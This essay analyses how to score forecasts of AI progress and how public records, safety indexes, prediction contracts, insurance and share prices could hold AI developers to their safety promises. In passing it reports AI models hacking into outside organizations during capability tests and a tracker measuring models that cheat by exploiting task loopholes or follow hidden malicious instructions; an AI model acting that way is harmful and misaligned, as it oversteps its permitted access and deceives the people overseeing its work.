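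Even an honest forecaster's average score depends heavily on the questions. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* lists the blogger's own results in separate contests. His Brier scores ran from 0.12 to 0.28, and his placings from 2nd of 838 to 552nd of 709. A score of 0.23 put him 17th of 378 in one contest, while a better score of 0.21 put him 138th of 2,087 in another. To compare people fairly, the scorer can subtract the score of a reference forecast, such as the median of everyone who answered, on the same question at the same time. Someone who picks near-certain questions and agrees with everybody then scores about zero.

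### How many questions a record needs

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and one scores 0.02 better on average. By the formula above, that is the gap between someone who knows the exact odds and someone whose probabilities are typically 14 points off, since 0.14² is about 0.02. On a single question the difference between their scores can go either way. Let its standard deviation be 0.2. Over *n* questions, the average difference then has a standard deviation of 0.2/√*n*, and it has to be at least 1.96 times that to count as more than luck at the 95% level. So

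*n* = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384

Even the estimate of 384 questions is optimistic, because if the true gap is exactly 0.02, the observed gap will fall short of the threshold in about half of all contests of that length. Detecting the gap four times in five takes about 785 questions.

| True gap in average Brier score | Questions for a gap of that size to pass the test | Questions to pass it four times in five |
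|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15 | 31 |
| 0.05 | 61 | 126 |
| 0.02 | 384 | 785 |
| 0.01 | 1,537 | 3,140 |

Practitioners' estimates of how many questions are needed differ mainly because they concern different gaps between forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest of the 2010s, puts the number at around 100 to tell consistently accurate people from lucky guessers. The project took nine months to ask that many. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* puts the number at more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. On the assumptions above, 100 questions can reveal a gap of about 0.04, and 1,000 can reveal a gap of about 0.012.

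*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, by a Metaculus employee, reaches similar conclusions using a simulation that doesn't assume a standard deviation. The simulation draws true probabilities at random, gives them to a perfect forecaster, and creates worse forecasters by adding errors of various sizes. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. In a contest of 50 questions, the worst forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and a forecaster with errors half as large did so about 24% of the time.

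Real contests have the same limit. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters on Metaculus outscored a team of AI systems by 0.26 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the gap, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time. The win is therefore no reason to trust the professionals' next forecast more than the AI team's.

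Forecasts on AI questions also tend to go wrong together. If models improve faster than expected in a given year, a cautious forecaster will miss on mathematics, coding and revenue. If the score differences on any two questions have correlation *r*, then *n* questions carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.2, forty questions are equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, and no number of questions from that year is equivalent to more than five. So a long list of AI forecasts made in the same month may show only whether the forecaster expected that year to be fast or slow. Someone who answered ten questions a month would in any case need more than three years to reach 384.

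### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

The longest-running evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and the others were superforecasters, people who did best in the Good Judgment Project's contests. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

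| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The multiplying rule would give the experts about 65 times the superforecasters' weight after these four results. That is far too much, because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single event, with the typical ratio between the two columns, the experts' advantage is about 2.8 to 1.

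Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, though the superforecasters were less so. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A tendency to expect slow change hurt the superforecasters on AI but helped them on carbon capture, which is a reason to keep a separate record for each subject. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend formula.

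*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasting contests on AI benchmarks that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated the scores most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were best calibrated. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

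Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public that tracks what they expect and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). At the end of 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than forecast. The set had only 15 problems, so solving one more could raise a model's score by almost seven points.

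The panel did not do much better the next spring. It forecast the length of software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 from the superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The superforecasters had become less cautious by then and expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

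Benjamin Todd, a writer on the panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, that AI experts were better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of doing so by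 the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new. He also misread low benchmark scores. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks like a rise from 10% to 12%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

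Some forecasters did not underestimate the pace of AI progress. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI and two partners scored 421 people who had answered a survey about the coming year. Most were recruited through a newsletter and social media, and most were early in their careers. Half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
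|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well, perhaps because they already expected rapid progress, but they forecast only half of the actual revenue. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 30% in biological and similar weapons, and 65% in autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI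 dropped the category.

Todd's finding about company leaders needs some care because their claims seldom come with probabilities. His rule of thumb is that what they said would take six months took between six and 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades prominent claims about AI, has no such margin. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 claims and marked four as missed, three of which came from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Amodei's was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. These results are compatible with Todd's rule, because a claim that comes true nine months late is a miss on the ledger but a good forecast by his rule. A rival planning a release would care a great deal about the nine months, whereas a regulator drafting a law that takes two years to pass might prefer a leader whose predicted date was slightly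 too early to an expert whose date was several years too late.

The regulator will mostly want forecasts that nobody can score yet. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 that June did not count because the model had already been released. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the same experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

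Short-term records give little help in choosing between views on questions like these. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-run risk. Epoch AI reports that in the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to overtake humans by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

### Compiling records automatically

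Most people who influence AI policy never enter a forecasting contest. They make predictions in interviews, podcasts and blog posts, usually without a number. A website could gather these alongside forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and similar sites, let readers submit new ones for a moderator to check, and show all of each person's predictions on one page.

AI makes it cheap enough to score forecasters on a large scale. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the idea reliability tracking. A program would collect someone's public statements, pick out and date the specific claims, and sort them into facts, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against later events and the promises against what the person did. Readers would see a separate rating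 for each type of claim and could look up how the program arrived at it. Forethought estimates that this would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person, depending on how many claims the program checks and how thoroughly. Two AI models already independently check AI Forecast Ledger's verdicts, and Hindustan Times reports that the start-up Preseen is trying to score news pundits to decide which ones its forecasting system should use.

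Vague claims are the hardest to score. Forethought's best guess is to average over the plausible readings. Suppose a pundit says that AI will soon do most programming, and the checker gives 50% weight to a reading that comes true and 50% to readings that do not, so the claim earns half marks. But a pundit who is always ambiguous will always earn about half marks, like a forecaster who says 50% to everything, and will look better than a rival who made a bold, clear prediction and was wrong. So the ratings would need to show how much each person committed to as well as how often they were right. Forethought wants counter-metrics of this kind to track who says interesting things and who deletes old posts that have aged badly.

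A hit-or-miss grade also ignores the odds. The ledger's one hit is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Someone who thought this 20% likely and someone who thought it 90% likely would both be right to make that bet at long enough odds, but the second deserves far more credit. Without a stated probability, neither the Brier score nor the multiplying rule can distinguish the two forecasters.

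Forethought expects more trouble from people than from the technology. People with poor ratings would have reason to attack the tool or build a rival, and some might sue. Forethought suggests publishing the whole method so that anyone can audit it.

### Staking reputation and staking money

People stake their reputations even without such a system. An engineer who tells her manager that a model will be ready on Friday will look a little better if it is and noticeably worse if it isn't, so the manager can plan around her word. He may also decide that a surprising claim is worth checking, which gives her another reason to be careful before she makes it.

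An employee who gives her manager a forecast stakes his opinion of her. This works when he will soon see whether she was right. It works badly for a claim like "Slower releases would make AI safer", which he may never be able to check and on which he may be as biased as she is. She then gains most by saying what he already believes. A trader who buys a contract at 40 cents does not have to please anyone, because the official resolution determines whether she gains or loses. But a market needs someone to write a question that an official can settle, and few people would do that for the date of an office delivery.

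Questions put to forecasting panels can end up measuring what members think of the panel as well as what they think about AI. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, argues that panel members probably misread a long, complicated question about future AI progress. The wording allowed the institute that runs the survey to score the answers later, but it mixed up members' views about AI with their views about the panel's accuracy. The institute corrected its description of the question and said that its main findings stood. The panel's question on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any desk job as well as a top professional, has a similar problem because it asks when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. An expert who thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit this should give a later date than the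 one when she expects the system to exist.

A forecaster with a good record can publish a forecast she doesn't believe with little damage to that record. Suppose a forecaster who has answered 200 questions privately thinks it 80% likely that a dangerous capability will appear before the summer, but publishes 5% because she wants a regulator to wait. This raises her expected Brier score on that question by (0.80 − 0.05)², or about 0.56. Averaged over 201 questions, the increase is less than 0.003, which nobody would notice. Pushing the price in a busy prediction market from 80 cents to 5 would have cost her real money, because other traders would have bet against her.

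The multiplying rule penalizes her more heavily. If the capability appears, it cuts her weight to a twentieth of its previous value before rescaling, whereas an honest forecast would have left her with four-fifths. But by then the regulator has already waited. Using the median of many forecasts is safer, because one dishonest answer among fifteen can move the median no further than the nearest honest forecast. The median also made the institute's 2022 forecasts more accurate, so the regulator gives up little by not relying on a single top forecaster.

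## Tracking and trading on AI developers' reputations

AI developers promise to test models before releasing them, to protect them against theft and, in some cases, to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous. Courts will enforce few of these promises, so a customer or regulator who relies on one has to ask what the developer would lose by breaking it.

### When breaking a promise pays

In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained why a firm might keep a promise that no court will enforce. Customers who trust a firm keep buying from it at a price above what its product costs to make. If the firm cheats them, they leave and warn others, and the firm loses the extra profit on all its future sales. The firm profits from cheating only if it gains more at once than those future profits are worth.

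In practice customers may never find out. If a firm gains *G* by breaking a promise, customers have a chance *q* of discovering it, and the trust it would then lose is worth *V*, breaking the promise pays when

*G* > *q* × *V*

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $500 million by skipping a safety test and releasing its model early. Its customers' trust brings in $200 million of extra profit a year. If those profits would continue forever, they are worth 200/0.10, or $2 billion, today at an interest rate of 10%. If the developer would lose all of them when caught, skipping the test is profitable on average only when the chance of detection is below 25%. The expected loss is $200 million at a 10% chance of detection and $800 million at a 40% chance.

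The result also depends on how far ahead the developer looks. If it discounts the future at 25% a year, because a rival may soon overtake it or its money may run out, the same trust is worth only $800 million and the break-even chance rises to 62.5%. Slow discovery also weakens deterrence. At the original 10% rate, a 40% chance that customers learn the truth six years later has an expected cost of about $452 million in today's money, too little to deter the developer.

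A public record works by raising *q*. Someone has to record what each developer promised, check what it did and publish the result where customers will see it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives two precedents. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings, and companies selling AI narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made them public.

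### Safety grades and incident records

The broadest record of AI developers' conduct is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. It also sends the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in what they have published. Seven outside experts then grade each company in the areas they know about, and the institute averages their grades within each area and then across areas.

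| Company | Answered the survey | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 |
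| Mistral | No | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more they can credit, and taking part in the survey is one of the indicators.

Small differences can decide the letter grades. Anthropic missed a B−, which starts at 2.7, by 0.04, and OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. If all seven experts had graded every area, one expert could have raised Anthropic's average by about 0.04 by grading it one step higher in each. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

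The experts mostly have to rely on what companies choose to publish. For example, the institute cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. The institute also says it must assume that official reports are truthful. In September 2026 Google admitted that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its abilities. Google made the admission after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The experts had received their evidence on 3 June, so Google's C grade does not reflect the break-ins.

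Scorecards for particular promises also depend on what companies disclose. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to grade 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. The average company earned about half the available points overall, but only 17% of those for protecting its models from theft. A low score there could mean that a company's security was poor or just that it kept its security measures private.

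The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, and one of its indicators is the pledges they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The 2026 edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place. Yet those four companies have the four best grades. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no safety framework, so they had less to retreat from, and a scorecard that only counted broken promises would favor companies that made none.

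A list of trackers overstates the number of independent records. SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, but the index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two means less. As of mid-2026, two trackers run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had not been updated since September 2025, and a record that depends on one person's spare time puts less pressure on developers.

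Tests of the models themselves give different results. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, runs a tracker with 17 benchmarks. In its test of cheating, where a model exploits loopholes instead of doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But two other Google models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, which took them over about 2.4% of the time. A single grade for Google would hide both results from a hospital choosing a model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns that the index does not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

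Other records document harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Its volunteers and editors rely largely on news reports, which limits what engineers can learn from it about causes. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 of its incidents, argues that the database is more useful for seeing how companies, victims and lawmakers respond after a failure.

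Allmendinger and colleagues compared such incidents with what companies tell their investors. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would think important, and companies can be held liable for misleading statements. The researchers used two Claude models to sort incidents and passages from filings into 24 types of risk, and people who checked samples mostly agreed with the sorting. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of these cases the company had never disclosed that type of risk, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. If detection depended on companies' own reports, the developer in the example would expect to lose at most $40 million by skipping its test.

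For 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, filings covered the type of risk involved. They did so for only 2% of harms to public information, democracy or the balance of power. One incident in the second group was a change to Google's search results that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. The news sites have little business to take away from Google, so losing their trust adds little to *V*. Even perfect detection would not deter a developer from harming people who have no way to penalize it.

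### Contracts on a reputation

A published grade soon goes out of date. Within ten weeks of the index's cut-off for evidence, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had hacked into other organizations. The index could not reflect this until its next edition, but people trading contracts on the next grade could have reacted the day each disclosure came out. Such a contract might be worded as follows.

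| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's overall score in the first AI Safety Index whose cut-off date for evidence falls in 2027 |
| Payout | The holder receives 20 cents for each point of the score. A score of 2.66 pays 53.2 cents, and the highest possible score, 4.3, pays 86 cents. |
| Other side | The seller deposits 86 cents minus the price and receives whatever remains of the 86 cents after the holder's payout. |
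| Close of trading | Trading stops when the Future of Life Institute sends its evidence to the reviewers. |
| Source | The exchange uses the score on the institute's website seven days after publication and ignores later corrections. |
| Change of method | If the institute changes its scale, the exchange converts the score in proportion. If it stops publishing an overall score, the exchange averages the area scores. |
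| No result | If the institute has published no score for Anthropic by 31 December 2027, the exchange cancels all trades and returns the money. |
| Excluded traders | The institute's staff, its reviewers and their households may not trade. |
| Limit | Nobody may hold more than 50,000 contracts. |

A price of 50 cents would mean that traders expect a score of about 2.5. Suppose a trader learns of a hidden incident that should lower Anthropic's grade by a full letter in one of the six areas. That lowers the overall score by a sixth of a point and the payout by 3.3 cents, so at the limit of 50,000 contracts she can make at most about $1,700. A contract that pays $1 if Anthropic gets a B− or better would offer her a much larger profit, since the news might cut its chance from 45% to 10%. But one generous reviewer could decide that contract. The institute could reduce this problem by using more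 reviewers and publishing the spread of their grades.

Either contract would let people bet against a reputation they think is too good. In *Reputation Markets*, the investor Torenberg compares reputations to shares that can trade far above their real worth, and describes people who build their reputations mainly by associating with impressive people. Someone who sees through an inflated reputation normally gains nothing by saying so, but with a contract she could sell at the inflated price. The payout would still depend on what the reviewers think, and a developer could raise its grade by publishing more without becoming safer.

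A contract on a dated commitment does not need reviewers. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Both promises specify dates or lengths of time, so a contract could pay $1 if Anthropic breaks either. But outsiders cannot see when a training run starts, so the contract would need an auditor with access to the company's computing records. If Anthropic's own announcements settled it, the contract would mainly measure what Anthropic chose to announce.

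Some conduct takes decades to judge. Hanson imagined a market on Wegener's theory of continental drift in which an official body of geologists might judge the theory after a century, although most traders would have sold long before, as opinion settled. The same approach could work for people. A foundation could pay a panel to rate in 2046 how responsibly each AI developer's leaders acted in 2026, using documents that are secret today. If people could trade on those ratings now, the prices would give executives who care how history will judge them a rough idea of the verdict while they still had time to change course.

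### Developers' forecasts of their own safety

A developer could also publish probabilities for its own safety claims and let an outsider score them. AI companies now seldom make checkable statements about risk, and this would give regulators some. The table shows an invented developer's forecasts for the three months after a release, next to those of a panel of outsiders. The last row gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

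| Claim | Developer | Panel | True? | Developer's squared gap | Panel's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes a general way around the model's safeguards | 0.90 | 0.60 | No | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| A review of all test logs finds no break-ins to outside systems | 0.95 | 0.85 | No | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| The developer publishes its safety report on release day | 0.98 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.01 |
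| The developer trains no larger model before an outside security review ends | 0.95 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The developer did worse than the panel overall, though four claims are too few to prove much. It beat the panel on the last two, whose outcomes were within its control. A developer could improve its score by adding dozens of claims about outcomes it controls, so the scorer should choose the claims and score promises separately from predictions.

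The claim about test logs raises a different problem, because a developer that does not look for break-ins will not find any. Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three organizations only after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Before giving a developer credit for reporting no break-ins, an outsider needs to see the logs, or at least confirm that somebody searched them properly.

A developer loses little from a false forecast if the only penalty is a slightly worse score. It can raise the penalty by trading on its forecast. Suppose it forecasts a 5% chance that the review will find a break-in, and offers to sell 10 million contracts, at 6 cents each, that pay $1 if the review finds one. If all the contracts sell, the developer can expect to make $100,000 if the true chance is 5%, but to lose $1.4 million if it is 20%. Outsiders who suspect the chance is that high have a reason to buy. If the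 developer publishes the 5% forecast but refuses to sell at 6 cents, its customers have some reason to doubt the forecast.

Forethought suggests funding the scoring of firms' statements by selling the results to finance companies that would trade on them. This would work only if safety claims affect a firm's value.

### Whether anyone punishes unsafe conduct

There is some evidence that staff opinion influences AI developers. According to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before its delay, and that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei said that the delay was a proactive choice and that no safety incident had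 triggered it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the criticism mattered. A company that competes for a small number of skilled researchers has good reason to care what they think.

Buyers seem to respond mainly to risks to themselves. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to companies adopting AI. They note that suppliers have offered customers unlimited compensation for losses to keep sales up. A customer with such a guarantee has less reason to ask whether the model is safe for others.

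Economists use event studies to test whether investors punish a company for bad news. They estimate how much the company's share price would have moved if it had only followed the market, then subtract this from how much it moved when the news came out. If a share falls 3% on a day when it was expected to fall 1%, the abnormal return is −2%. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents at five American firms. With so few firms, one very large loss can produce this result, since four losses of 5% and one of 85% also average 21%.

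Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang and others that share prices fall less after an incident if the company had already disclosed that type of risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk when they bought the shares, in which case the company had already been penalized through a lower share price. But a company could also protect its share price by adding a general warning to its filings and changing nothing else.

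News about one AI company also moves the shares of others. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel raising the share price of its rival AMD. Suppose Intel falls 10%, AMD rises 5%, and AMD makes up a fifth of the index used to represent the market. The index rises 1%, so Intel's abnormal loss is calculated as 11% instead of 10%. A safety scandal could instead make a company's abnormal loss look too small, because investors who expect new regulation may sell every AI company at once.

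Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 should eventually give clearer evidence, since its only business is AI. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that its prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the company had disclosed Claude's break-ins less than four months earlier. Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains* reports that investors still asked for seven times as many shares as were on offer. Safety concerns may have lowered the price they were willing to pay, but nobody can observe what they would have paid for a safer Anthropic.

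Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, 17% above the offer price of $83, and lost about 10% the next day. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that investors blamed doubts about AI spending, and that one fund manager did not think investors saw anything inherently wrong with the company. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reports that the price fell below $83 for the first time on 24 November, during a wider sell-off of technology shares. The next day it touched $73.85.

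Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day it announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. MSCI, whose indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, so those funds had to buy the shares. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors rewarded caution. The price had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). It rose another 8.3% on 3 December, the day Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its main index, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

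At the least, investors did not sell heavily when Anthropic said it would slow down. This matters to a developer that is considering a delay and fears that shareholders will punish it, but it is weak evidence of how investors would react to a broken promise.

Movements this large would hide any ordinary penalty. Suppose a safety failure takes 1% off the price and other news moves it with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points a day. By the same test as for forecasters' records, a study would need about 246 failures, or (1.96 × 8)², to distinguish the penalty from luck. Yet a 1% fall would take $12 billion off Anthropic's market value, which The Korea Times put at $1.2 trillion when the shares stood at $87. If investors reliably reacted this way, a 5% chance of discovery would be enough to deter the developer in the example from skipping its $500 million test.

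The record of the past few months is the strongest reason to doubt that investors care about safety. Several leading developers disclosed break-ins by their models and four had weakened their promises to pause, and then the best-graded of them completed the largest stock market listing in history. According to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026), investors are still working out how to value the company and have little financial history to use. They may come to care more about safety once a failure has cost a listed AI company a lot of money.

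### Insurance, audits and procurement

A developer's reputation suffers after somebody has caught it, but insurers, auditors and large buyers can ask for proof beforehand. Suppose that governments and hospitals bring the developer in the example $600 million in profit, and that they buy only models with a certificate from an independent tester. If the developer skips the test, it is certain to lose the $600 million, which is more than the $500 million it gained. Because nobody has to discover anything, the customers' rule has the same effect as a very high *q*.

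Tomei and colleagues use a formula to show why a buyer might pay for such assurance. A cautious buyer values an investment at *E* − *λσ*, where *E* is the expected return, *σ* is its standard deviation and *λ* is the buyer's dislike of uncertainty. Suppose a hospital with a *λ* of 0.5 expects to save $1 million with supplier A (standard deviation $800,000) and $800,000 with supplier B (standard deviation $200,000). It values A at $1 million − 0.5 × $800,000, or $600,000, and B at $700,000. If an audit halves the uncertainty about A, A's value rises to $800,000 and it wins the contract. A supplier that knows its model is reliable therefore gains by allowing an audit.

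Insurance rewards precautions more directly. Insurers that cover cyberattacks charge less to firms with good defenses and turn away those with poor ones. Tomei and colleagues also describe owners of commercial buildings who replaced roofs and made other repairs to lower their premiums. An AI insurer could similarly ask for test results before setting a price. The premium would give customers a running estimate of the risk from a company that loses money if the estimate is too low.

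AI is harder to insure than roofs because insurers cannot easily inspect how a model reaches its answers, the law on who pays for its mistakes is unsettled, and many customers depend on the same few models. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, can expect to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will seldom pay more than $20 million in a year. If all the clients use one model and fail together, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

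One way to cover such a loss is a catastrophe bond, which is similar to an event contract. Its buyers lose their money if a stated disaster happens. If a safe one-year bond pays 4% and the catastrophe bond pays 9%, a buyer who does not mind risk expects the same return from both when the chance of the disaster is about 4.6%, since 0.954 × 1.09 is 1.04. A regulator could use the bond's price to estimate how likely investors think a major AI failure is, though their risk aversion may make the failure look more likely than it is. As with event contracts, the event that triggers payment may not match the harm people suffer.

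Auditors have their own conflicts of interest, since the companies they examine often pay them or control what they see. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, and placing evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Such evaluators could make detection more likely without waiting for companies to volunteer information.

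None of these arrangements protects people who cannot make a claim. An insurer pays only for losses that somebody can recover, and a hospital's tender protects its patients but not a foreign news site that loses its readers. Tomei and colleagues do not think market forces alone can protect society, and Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to hold companies to account for harms that now cost them nothing. The developer in the example, with a 10% chance of detection and $2 billion of trust at stake, would have to face another $3 billion in fines or damages before it paid to run the test.

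## Trading by people inside AI companies

When an AI developer skips a safety test, its staff are usually the first people outside the boardroom to know. If they traded on that knowledge, customers and regulators would learn some of it from market prices. But an employee who trades on her employer's secrets breaks a duty to the employer, may commit a crime, and wins money from people who knew less.

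### How insiders affect a price

A standard economic model shows how insiders can make a price more accurate while making the market less attractive to everyone else. Suppose a contract on whether Developer X will release its next model by 30 June stands at 50 cents. One trader in ten is an insider who knows the answer, and the other nine buy or sell at random. The market maker cannot tell which traders are insiders. If the release is coming, 55% of orders will be buys, because all the insiders and half of the others will buy. If it isn't, 45% will be. A buy order is therefore weak evidence of a release, and the market maker breaks even only by selling at 55 cents and buying at 45.

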